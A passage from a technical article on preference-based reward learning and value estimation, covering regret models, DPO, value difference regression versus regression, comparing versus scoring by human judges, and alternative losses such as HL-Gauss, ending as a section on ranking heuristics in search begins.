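1. People watch two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and say which they prefer.
2. A network learns a reward r̂(s,a) for each step. The loss is logistic, and a segment's score is the sum of its rewards.
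3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise r̂.

The sum in stage 2 is the segment's partial return. It leaves out everything that happens after the segment ends.

Only stage 3 uses a value function, a critic that usually learns by TD to predict the sum of future r̂. The comparisons therefore train the reward model, and pointwise regression trains the critic. Language models are a special case because the usual pipeline treats a whole answer as a single action. With only one step, the action value is the expected reward, so the reward model can also serve as a critic, for example in best-of-K selection.

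### What the fitted function represents

Stage 2 fits a function g so that the difference between two sums of g predicts people's choices. Calling g a reward is an assumption about how people judge. It might be closer to an action value if they look ahead to the consequences of an action, or to an advantage if they judge how good a decision was in the circumstances.

Some comparisons cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose that two candidate functions differ only by a term c(s) that depends on the state. For actions a and b in the same state, the difference between their scores is

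[g(s,a) + c(s)] − [g(s,b) + c(s)] = g(s,a) − g(s,b),

so c(s) cancels. If the actions come from different states s and u, then c(s) − c(u) remains. Since Q(s,a) and A(s,a) differ by V(s), they predict the same choices within a state and different choices across states.

Suppose the thermostat's optimal action values at 65°F are 8 for high, 7 for low and 3 for off. At 60°F, the best setting is high, with a value of 6. The immediate reward is zero at both temperatures. The table gives the probability of each choice under the Bradley-Terry model.

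| Choice | g is the reward | g is Q | g is the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High over low, both at 65°F | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Low at 65°F over high at 60°F | 50% | 73% | 27% |

In the second row, low at 65°F has a higher value than high at 60°F, even though low is a mistake at 65°F and high is the best action available at 60°F.

### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge segments by regret. In this model, a segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

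regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the state value under an optimal policy. Take a task that costs 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a coin toss. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4.

If two segments start in the same state, V\*(start) cancels. If both also end the episode, V\*(end) is zero for each, so the two models agree.

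To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards explained as dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had passed a comprehension check. The average logistic loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the two models is modest, with the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the actual choice rising from about 54% under partial return to 57% under regret.

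Rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned under the other model when there were roughly 20 to 90 preferences, but rewards from both models always did so with about 180 or more.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the set of optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the higher reward were 9. Noiseless comparisons based on partial return rank the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so they can't determine which action is better. Comparisons based on regret can, because regret depends on an action's expected return rather than on the outcome that happened to occur.

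The regret model has its own weaknesses. It assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and fitting a reward under it requires the optimal values for a reward that changes with every update. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains appealing because it makes reward learning simpler.

### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret but the pipeline assumes partial return, stage 2 learns an advantage function and stage 3 treats it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this mistake does surprisingly little harm.

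Using exact advantages as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages. At 65°F, for example, the thermostat would receive 0 for high, −1 for low and −5 for off. The highest possible total reward from any state is therefore 0, which the agent gets only by always taking an optimal action. Learning is also easier than with the original reward, because each mistake immediately brings a negative reward.

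Learned advantages may be off by a constant, however, because adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change a comparison between segments of equal length. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, moving back and forth between two neighbouring states has a total advantage of −2. If every score is 1.5 too high, the total becomes +1, and an agent that treats the scores as rewards will never go to the goal. The shift doesn't affect an agent that takes the action with the highest score in each state.

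Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy ended the episode. They could reduce the problem by including segments that continue past the end of an episode with no further reward, which moved the highest score in each state closer to zero.

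They also reinterpreted the fine-tuning of chat models such as ChatGPT by treating the fitted scores as advantages. That fine-tuning treated each reply as a one-step problem, although a conversation may continue for many turns. Choosing the highest-scoring reply ignores later turns if the scores are rewards, but is optimal for the whole conversation if they are optimal advantages. The second interpretation requires raters to take later turns into account. The study can't establish whether they do, because it tested preferences about delivery vans on a grid.

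### Learning the policy directly

If the comparisons already contain advantages, there may be no need for a reward or a critic. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove both by using a fact about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal policy satisfies

A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s).

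Replacing the advantage in the regret model with α log π(a|s) makes the policy its own scoring function, which is trained with the logistic loss. This also removes the undetermined constant, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments, it did better than the earlier methods on five of them. When learning from images, it did about as well on most tasks as a baseline that learned a reward and then a critic, and it used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. The comparisons in these tasks came from the advantages of a trained expert agent, which suits the regret model. Results with real human preferences were mixed, with scores of 109 against the baseline's 89 on one dataset for a hopping robot and 48 against 72 on one for a walking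 robot.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea for language models. It starts from a model π_ref and penalises departures from it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy under this penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

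r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels for two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore apply the logistic loss to the difference between their log-ratios, which it could not do for answers to different prompts. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of their method in which the compared segments are single steps from the same state.

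In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret DPO as value learning over tokens, the pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. For the optimal policy, β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] is the token's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). The current state and the chosen token determine the next state, so adding these advantages over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is the term β log Z(x) from the equation above. If the reference model's term is counted as part of the reward, the language model's scores before the softmax are action values divided by β, up to a constant for each state.

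The policy can be read as an advantage function at the optimum, but training on a finite dataset may not reach that optimum. Hejna and colleagues point out that many policies can fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody compared, so they add a term that favours actions in the dataset. Even a perfect fit gives advantages rather than state values, so the policy alone can't supply V(s′) for a bootstrapped target.

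### Making preferences from a critic

The same losses can train a policy when numerical rewards exist. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called the Dual-Feedback Actor. It can use human comparisons, but it can also make its own from a critic:

1. Take a state s from stored experience and the action the agent took there.
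2. Find the most similar other state in storage and take the action from that state as the alternative.
3. Label whichever action has the higher Q in state s as the winner.
4. Train the policy with the logistic loss on α[log π(winner|s) − log π(loser|s)].

The critic itself still learns from rewards by regression. Only the policy learns from the order.

Khorasani and colleagues prove a link to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy to earn reward while staying random. Suppose the comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model in which the log-odds are β times the difference in optimal Q, where Q includes SAC's bonus for randomness. (Here β measures how consistent the judge is.) Suppose also that every pair of actions is equally common and that the policy can assign any probabilities in each state. The loss is then lowest when the policy's predicted choices match the judge's,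 so

α[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)].

This makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)/α), which is SAC's optimal policy at temperature α/β.

The control experiments violate the theorem's main assumption, although the paper presents them as confirming the theorem. The action with the higher Q is always labeled the winner, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. With error-free labels, the logistic loss has no minimum, so it doesn't lead to SAC's policy. Choosing each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability would restore the link between the loss and that policy.

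The method still matched or exceeded SAC on all six simulated control tasks, with smoother learning curves, over 10 million steps and five runs per task. On one task, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the researchers could not find settings that let SAC learn at all. The comparison may not show SAC at its best, because it used small networks and stored only the latest 20,000 steps, whereas SAC commonly stores a million. The search for similar states also added time. On the pendulum, for example, the method took 8 hours instead of 6.5.

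In a separate grid-world test, the only feedback was comparisons of whole episodes. The Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster than a pipeline with a reward model and performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true rewards. Each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated judges, which removes most of the noise. If each judge has a 55% chance of preferring the better episode, the majority prefers it about 99% of the time. Runs with smaller panels showed the same pattern.

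#### Keeping the size of the gap

A critic knows how much better one action is than another, so a policy can learn from the gap instead of the order. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a squared difference loss for this. Their policy learns from a fixed dataset, so it should earn reward without straying far from the actions in the data. For two actions sampled from the current policy, the loss moves log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) towards

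Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) + (1/λ)[log π_D(a|s) − log π_D(b|s)],

where π_D is an estimate of the policy that produced the data and λ sets its influence. Neither Q nor the estimate of π_D has to be normalised, because any constant for the state cancels. Suppose that high leads low by 1 in value, but low is four times as common in the data. With λ = 1, the target is 1 − log 4, or about −0.39, so the policy prefers low by about 60 to 40. A method that used only the order of the Q values would have no way to make this trade-off.

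Srinivasan and Knottenbelt tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. It had the highest score on five of six datasets in which a simulated robot navigates a maze. On the two datasets for the largest maze, it scored 70 and 72, against 60 and 57 for the next best methods. It also had the highest score on four of nine datasets of running and hopping robots, and on three of nine image-based datasets. Imitating the data was best on another three of the image-based datasets. The method differs from its competitors in several ways, including how it models the data, so these scores don't show how much the difference loss contributed.

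### Ratings as an order

People can also rate one behaviour at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, divides the range of returns into intervals, one per rating, and pulls each predicted return towards the middle of its interval. This treats the rating almost as a number, whereas *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings.

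R4 samples one trajectory (a recorded course of behaviour) from each rating class, predicts the return of each and ranks the predictions. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks to get a useful gradient. Like the standard pipeline, it learns a reward function and leaves the value function to a later stage.

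Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that rank every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. The true reward is therefore always among them, which the interval method can't guarantee. But other reward functions may be too, and some may have different optimal policies. In the example of the risky action, ratings of good for a win, neutral for the safe outcome and bad for a loss are consistent with a reward of either 9 or 11 for a win.

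In simulations, R4 learned significantly faster than one rating-based and three preference-based methods on three of six robot tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. In a study with eight people, it also did better than the interval method on both tasks, although participants used 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The human study did not include a pairwise-comparison method, so the evidence that ratings are better than comparisons comes only from simulated feedback.

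### Preferences that no single score can express

Every method so far assumes that each option has a score and that people tend to prefer the option with the higher score. This assumption fails if preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people share the thermostat. One ranks the settings high, low, off, another low, off, high, and the third off, high, low. A majority of two to one then prefers high to low, low to off, and off to high. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the fitted model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that a single person can also have cyclic preferences, for example by always choosing the option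 that is better on two of three features.

Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the reward with a preference margin M, which compares two state-action pairs and reverses its sign when they are swapped. A reward function r is the special case in which M is r(s,a) − r(s′,a′). In that case, the margin of pair x over pair z equals the margin of x over y plus the margin of y over z, which is impossible when preferences form a cycle (x over y, y over z, and z over x).

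A policy is optimal in this setting if no other policy beats it on average when M compares the state-action pairs the two policies visit in the long run. For the three people, always choosing high loses to always choosing off. Choosing each setting a third of the time ties with every policy, so it is optimal.

Such problems are not much harder to solve than those with ordinary rewards. If every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and a linear program can find it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as for ordinary rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues also give an iterative method for larger problems and test a neural-network version on 13 tasks. A critic can still learn a value function, because the average margin of each state-action pair against a fixed opponent is an ordinary reward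 that changes only when the opponent does.

The objection applies mainly when comparisons are the only feedback. Comparisons made by sorting numbers, such as estimated action values, can't form a cycle, but comparisons based on which action gets the higher return more often can. Suppose action A is equally likely to return 2, 4 or 9, action B 1, 6 or 8, and action C 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine pairings. All three average 5, so comparing average returns would show that they are equally good.

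## When should comparing beat regressing, according to theory and controlled tests?

When numerical rewards are available, an agent can learn from the numbers themselves or from comparisons between them. Tests of which works better have given mixed results. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tried both on Atari games, and neither consistently gave higher returns. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues published a theory of when comparing should help and tested it on synthetic problems and language models.

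### An offset that every action shares

The theory covers one-step decisions. A dataset contains N_x contexts, such as prompts, and N_a actions for each context, such as answers. Each action has a numerical reward, so there are N = N_x·N_a rewards. Value regression fits a function to the rewards. Value difference regression (differencing) fits the gaps between rewards from the same context. Both use squared error, and both end with a policy that picks the action with the highest score.

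The main assumption is that the expected reward has two parts:

r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x).

The learner's function class contains f, but b can be any function of the context. If a grader marks every essay on one topic generously, that generosity is part of b and cancels in the difference between two scores on that topic.

Suppose two actions earn 6 and 5, made up of learnable parts of 1 and 0 plus an offset of 5. The learner has only two candidate functions. The first scores the actions 1 and 0, so its squared errors are 25 and 25. The second scores them 2 and 3, so its squared errors are 16 and 4. Regression selects the second, and the agent picks the worse action however much data it has. Differencing compares the true gap of 1 with the candidates' gaps of 1 and −1, so it selects the first. Lee and colleagues prove that on some problems regression keeps a constant regret, while the probability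 that differencing has any regret falls exponentially with the number of contexts.

The same failure occurs in Weaver and Baxter's two-state system, where fitting the general level of the values reversed their order. Regression can avoid it without comparisons by adding a separate adjustable constant in each context. The best constant cancels the average error in that context, and by the centring identity the remaining loss is the difference loss. With squared error, comparing is therefore the same method as regressing with a free constant per context.

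Differencing needs at least two rewarded actions in the same context, which ordinary reinforcement learning data rarely contain. An agent that chose its actions at random with known probabilities can do without the second action. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) models the reward as an arbitrary baseline that changes over time plus a learnable effect of the action. If the agent gives a treatment with probability π, and the reward is multiplied by 1 − π after a treatment and by −π otherwise, the result averages π(1 − π) times the treatment's effect. The baseline cancels on average but still adds noise.

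### What the error bounds contain

Lee and colleagues bound the squared error in the scores after subtracting each context's average error, since only the remaining error can affect the choice. For a finite set of candidate functions, the bounds are roughly

regression: 2ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N

differencing: F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N.

These leave out constants and a logarithmic factor for the number of candidates, which multiplies every term except 2ε.

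- ε is the squared error of the best candidate function. An offset that no candidate can represent makes it positive, and more data does not reduce it.
- F is the largest score that any candidate gives. The term F²/N_x is in both bounds because extra actions in familiar contexts teach the learner little about new contexts.
- σ² is the variance of the noise, which averages out over all N rewards.
- R is the largest possible reward. A big offset can make R much larger than F. Regression divides F·R by the number of contexts, while differencing divides it by the number of rewards.

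With the constants restored, the F·R term is 4F·R/N_x for regression and about 21F·R/N for differencing, so it is smaller for differencing only if each context has at least six actions.

A bound on the error leads to a bound on regret only if the data sufficiently cover the actions that matter. Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, because one bound may be looser than the other. The proof that regression can fail avoids this problem, but an earlier argument for ranking by Lyu and colleagues does not. They state that a ranking loss provably outperforms squared error for choosing designs from a fixed dataset, under certain conditions. Their regression bound contains the 1/γ² factor described earlier, so it becomes very loose when the gap γ between near-optimal and worse designs is small. Their ranking bound lacks this factor but has an extra term for the mismatch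 between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. The regression bound has no mismatch term, even though low error on poor designs doesn't guarantee low error on the best ones.

For linear functions of d features, the bounds (again without constants and logarithms) are

regression: ε + ε_x·d/N_x + ε_z·d/N_x² + (ε_a + σ²)·d/N + R²·α₀²·d/N²

differencing: σ²·d_C/N + R²·α_C²·d_C/N².

The four ε terms all come from misfit and are zero if the linear function can represent the full reward. ε_x measures the misfit shared by the actions in a context, so averaging over more actions doesn't reduce it. ε_a measures the part that varies between actions, which does average out, and ε_z is a worst-case measure. d_C is the number of independent directions in which the features of actions in the same context differ, so features that depend only on the context don't add to it.

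The constant α₀ measures how far the most extreme example lies from a typical one for single actions, and α_C measures the same for pairs of actions. A large value means the estimate may depend on a few rare examples. Either constant can be much larger than the other.

### Two small examples

Suppose one context has two actions, a common one and a rare one that makes up 1% of the data. The model scores the common action w and the rare action 2w. The gap between them is also w, so regression can learn it from rewards for the common action alone. Differencing learns only from pairs that contain both actions, which are about 2% of all pairs. Here α₀² is 3.9 and α_C² is 50.5. With equal noise, differencing needs roughly 100 times as much data to estimate w equally well, and more if it compares only a few actions at a time.

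Regression has an advantage only if the model is right about the level of the rewards. Suppose the true w is 1, but an offset of −2 changes the rewards from 1 and 2 to −1 and 0. Regression now gives w = −0.96 and ranks the common action higher, although its reward is lower by 1. Differencing still gives w = 1.

In the example that favours differencing, one feature is 1 in 1% of contexts and 0 elsewhere, whatever the action. The other feature is +1 for one action and −1 for the other, and both actions are equally common. Regression must estimate a weight for the rare context feature, which makes α₀² 50.5. Differencing drops that feature, since it can't affect the choice, and α_C² is only 2.

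However, this advantage appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/N², and it may not exist outside the bound. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, no unbiased linear method, including differencing, estimates the gaps more accurately than ordinary least squares if the linear model is correct and all rewards have independent noise of equal variance. In Lee and colleagues' sharper bound, regression's main noise term is likewise no larger than that of differencing under these conditions. The argument for differencing then depends on the offset rather than on the features.

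### A test with an adjustable offset

Lee and colleagues then built a problem in which they could vary the offset and the data separately. Each context is a point on a sphere in five dimensions, and the eight actions are the corners of a cube. An action's value depends on which of two opposite faces it lies on, and the better face depends on the context. In each context, the policy that collects the data favours one face and picks an action from the other with probability δ. Each dataset has 200 contexts with eight actions each.

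The table shows the regret of regression minus that of differencing, averaged over eight problems with 20 datasets each. A negative number means regression had lower regret. The offset is measured relative to the typical size of the true values, which is 1.

| Chance of the other face (δ) | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
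| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.034 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Without an offset, regression always does better, but by very little unless δ is zero. At δ = 0.02, only about 15% of contexts contain actions from both faces, but differencing still comes within 0.004 of regression. An offset a quarter the size of the true values roughly cancels regression's advantage, and larger offsets make regression clearly worse than differencing. If the data never contain the other face, differencing can't learn which face is better, and regression does better at every offset.

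The bottom row shows that an offset is not harmful in itself. Regression goes wrong when it can attribute the offset to the actions that are most common in the data. When both faces are equally common, it can attribute little of the offset to either one, so an offset twice the size of the true values causes a loss of only 0.005. The bound for regression is far too loose here, since its ε alone is 4.

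Both choices can therefore fail, and the size of the offset is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues also trained on mixtures of the two losses, choosing the weights by cross-validation with the difference loss on held-out contexts. When δ was above zero, regret was close to that of the better method. This approach did not help at δ = 0, because the held-out differences also contain no information about the other face.

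### Choosing among a language model's answers

The next test used 1,000 prompts, including chat requests, mathematics and programming problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 1,000 answers to each prompt, and three existing reward models each scored the answers. For each reward model, the researchers trained linear functions to predict its scores from 3,072 numbers taken from the language model's last layer. They trained on 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt. On the other 200 prompts, each function chose one of the 1,000 answers, and its regret was the difference in score between the best answer and the chosen one.

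With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, differencing had lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 answers, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it did not have a reliable advantage across all three. Sixty-four is far more than the four to nine answers per prompt that people ranked when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, although scores from a reward model are much cheaper than human judgements.

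Both methods used squared error and the same answers, so the shape of the loss can't explain the gain. The test doesn't show whether offsets explain it. Regression had one constant for all prompts, so its weights had to account for differences in scores between prompts. With 3,072 weights and only 800 training prompts, it could easily fit those differences in ways that don't carry over to new prompts, and more answers to the same prompts would not correct this. Giving regression one constant per prompt would remove the problem, apart from small differences in regularisation and in how the experiment sampled pairs.

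### A test in mathematics

Lee and colleagues also used learned scores to guide a tree search through solutions to competition problems. At each step, the search generated several next steps and used the scores to decide which to explore. The training labels came from an earlier search, which estimated how often each step led to a correct answer. The regression method fitted these estimates with squared error, while the comparison method turned them into pairs of better and worse steps and used a logistic loss.

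| Scoring function | Regression | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

The percentages are correct answers on 100 test problems, with one run of the search per method, so the differences of one and three problems could easily be chance. The experiment also changed the loss and the use of pairs together, so even a large difference would not have shown which change mattered.

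This was the only test with a ranking loss. The theorems cover only the squared difference loss, without bootstrapping. Lee and colleagues leave the logistic loss and the choice of pairs as open questions.

### When judges compare better than they score

In all of these tests, the comparisons came from existing numbers. Turning numbers into pairs can remove an offset, but it can't add information. Asking a judge for comparisons directly is different, because people may make fewer mistakes when they compare than when they score.

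Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to answer with numbers or to choose the larger or better of two items. To compare the two versions, they converted the numbers into orderings.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
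|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Taglines and search results had no correct answer, so for those tasks the error is how often people disagreed. In every task, comparing led to fewer errors and took less time. If people compared by first scoring both items in their heads, we'd have no reason to expect fewer errors, so they probably judge in some other way.

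A comparison still carries less information than a numerical score, so Shah and colleagues tested whether comparisons from five people give better estimates than scores from five people. After both sets of estimates were rescaled to the same range, the squared error for distances between cities was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only a little, scores were slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. For the distances, Kendall's tau was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores.

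Shah and colleagues also proved that, once there are enough judgements, the squared error of either method falls as 1/n, where n is the number of judgements. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how far apart the items can be, not on the number of judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a rule based on those quantities. But the 2014 bounds are too loose to settle most real cases. They guarantee that comparing is better only if its noise variance is less than 1/80 of the variance for scoring, and that it is worse only if its noise variance is more than 5,000 times the variance for scoring.

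With Gaussian noise, a comparison gives only the sign of a noisy difference. A direct calculation shows that if two options are equally good, the sign carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the noisy difference. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the sign carries only 13%, because almost every comparison gives the same result. For a large set of options with nearly equal values and a fixed number of judgements, comparing gives better estimates than scoring if its noise variance is below 4/π, or about 1.27, times that of scoring. For options that are far apart, comparing has to be much less noisy than that. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers before choosing a method.

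Language models used as judges show a similar pattern. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better recovered much of the lost information, so the model could often tell answers apart even when it scored them equally. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a smaller benefit on ratings of emotional responses to news. A scale built from comparisons made by five models matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

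### A better loss without comparisons

A ranking loss may do better than ordinary regression because it limits the effect of large errors, not because it uses comparisons. The slope of squared error grows with the size of the error, so a few very inaccurate targets can dominate training. The slope of the logistic ranking loss never exceeds 1 in size.

In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues changed the loss without using pairs. They divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the critic to predict a probability for each bin, using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The critic's value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. In their best version, HL-Gauss, a target of 7.3 becomes a bell curve centred on 7.3 and spread over about six bins. A simpler version puts 70% of the probability on a bin at 7 and 30% on a bin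 at 8.

HL-Gauss improved performance over squared error by about 30% on Atari games with a larger network, about 40% in the word game Wordle and 67% in simulated robot manipulation. Each target was still an ordinary TD target for a single action, so large gains are possible without comparisons.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested where the gains came from. Predicting probabilities for bins but training with squared error gave no improvement, so the cross-entropy loss was essential. When they removed the random repetition of actions from the Atari games, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage also disappeared when the critic learned the value of a fixed policy from a fixed dataset, instead of taking the maximum over its own changing estimates. The benefit seems to come largely from handling noisy and changing targets. The simpler two-bin version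 did worse than squared error in the online Atari test, so not every cross-entropy loss helps.

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why squared error can be a poor choice. In a one-step problem, the regret in a context is at most the absolute error for the best action plus the absolute error for the chosen one. Average regret is therefore at most the sum of the two mean absolute errors, and a mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean squared error. If the score is wrong by 0.5 in one context out of 100 and exact in the rest, the mean absolute error is 0.005 but the root mean squared error is 0.05.

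Minimising absolute error directly would not work, because it fits the median instead of the mean. Suppose one action pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while another always pays 3. The risky action has the higher average, 4, but its median is 0, so the agent would choose the safe one. Ayoub and colleagues instead use the log loss for rewards between 0 and 1,

y log(1/q) + (1 − y) log(1/(1 − q)),

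where y is the reward and q the prediction. Its minimum is at the mean. They bound the regret by a term proportional to √((1 − v\*)/n) plus one proportional to 1/n, where v\* is the average reward of the best policy and n is the number of contexts. If the best policy almost always gets close to the maximum reward, regret falls nearly as fast as 1/n. Elsewhere, the bound gives no faster rate than the usual 1/√n.

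They also show that squared error can fail to achieve this faster rate. In their example with n = 100, a common context always gives a reward of 0.995, and a rare one, which makes up 1% of cases, gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. The learner must choose between the true function, with values of 0.995 and 0.5, and a wrong one, with values of about 0.962 and 0. About 18% of the time, the sample contains the rare context exactly once, with a reward of 0. The true function then has a total squared error of 0.25, while the wrong one has 99 × 0.033², or 0.11, so the learner picks the wrong one. With the log loss, the learner picks the true function, because the log loss penalises small errors near the maximum reward much more heavily. The wrong function's log loss is 0.69 lower than the true function's on the rare context but about 2.35 higher on the others.

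In a small experiment, Ayoub and colleagues trained agents to balance a simulated pendulum, using linear functions and 45 datasets of random behaviour. When the features were coarse, agents trained with the log loss or a version with several bins failed less often than those trained with squared error. With finer features, all three losses gave similar performance, although agents trained with the log loss learned fastest.

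### A control that would separate the explanations

Cross-entropy reduces the influence of noisy or rare targets, but it still fits each value to its own target, so it doesn't remove an offset. Differencing removes the offset but increases the noise, because the difference between two independent rewards has twice the variance of one.

An experiment can separate the two effects by training the same network on the same labels with four losses:

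| Training signal | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | value regression | log loss or HL-Gauss |
| Pairs from the same context | value difference regression | logistic loss |

The logistic loss should use probabilities computed from the numerical gaps as its labels, because hard labels would introduce a third change by discarding the sizes of the gaps. A separate run with hard labels could measure the effect of using order alone.

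If cross-entropy on single values performs as well as the logistic loss on pairs, the comparisons were unnecessary. If both losses do better with pairs, the gain probably comes from removing the offset, and squared-error regression with one free constant per context should match value difference regression. The synthetic and answer-selection tests by Lee et al. cover only the squared-error column, while Farebrother et al. and Ayoub et al. cover only the single-value row. The mathematics test compares opposite corners of the table, as does any experiment that only replaces squared-error regression with a logistic ranking loss.

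## Does ranking states help search and game-playing programs?

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as the moves that solve a sliding puzzle. It has the rules, so it can compute each action's result without performing the action. There are usually too many sequences to try them all, so the program relies on a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the cost of getting from state s to the goal. The heuristic is a state value with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

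Best-first search keeps an open list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step, it removes the state with the lowest score and adds the states that are one action away from it. It stops when the state it removes is a goal. The score is

f(s) = αg(s) + βh(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the route from the start to s. A*, the classic version, uses α = β = 1. Greedy best-first search uses h alone.

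Only the order of scores in the open list affects the search. Applying a strictly increasing function to the heuristic h therefore doesn't change greedy search, just as applying one to state values doesn't change a greedy policy. A* adds h to the path cost so far, so the scale of h matters, as does the scale of state values when an agent adds them to rewards.

### Perfect ranking

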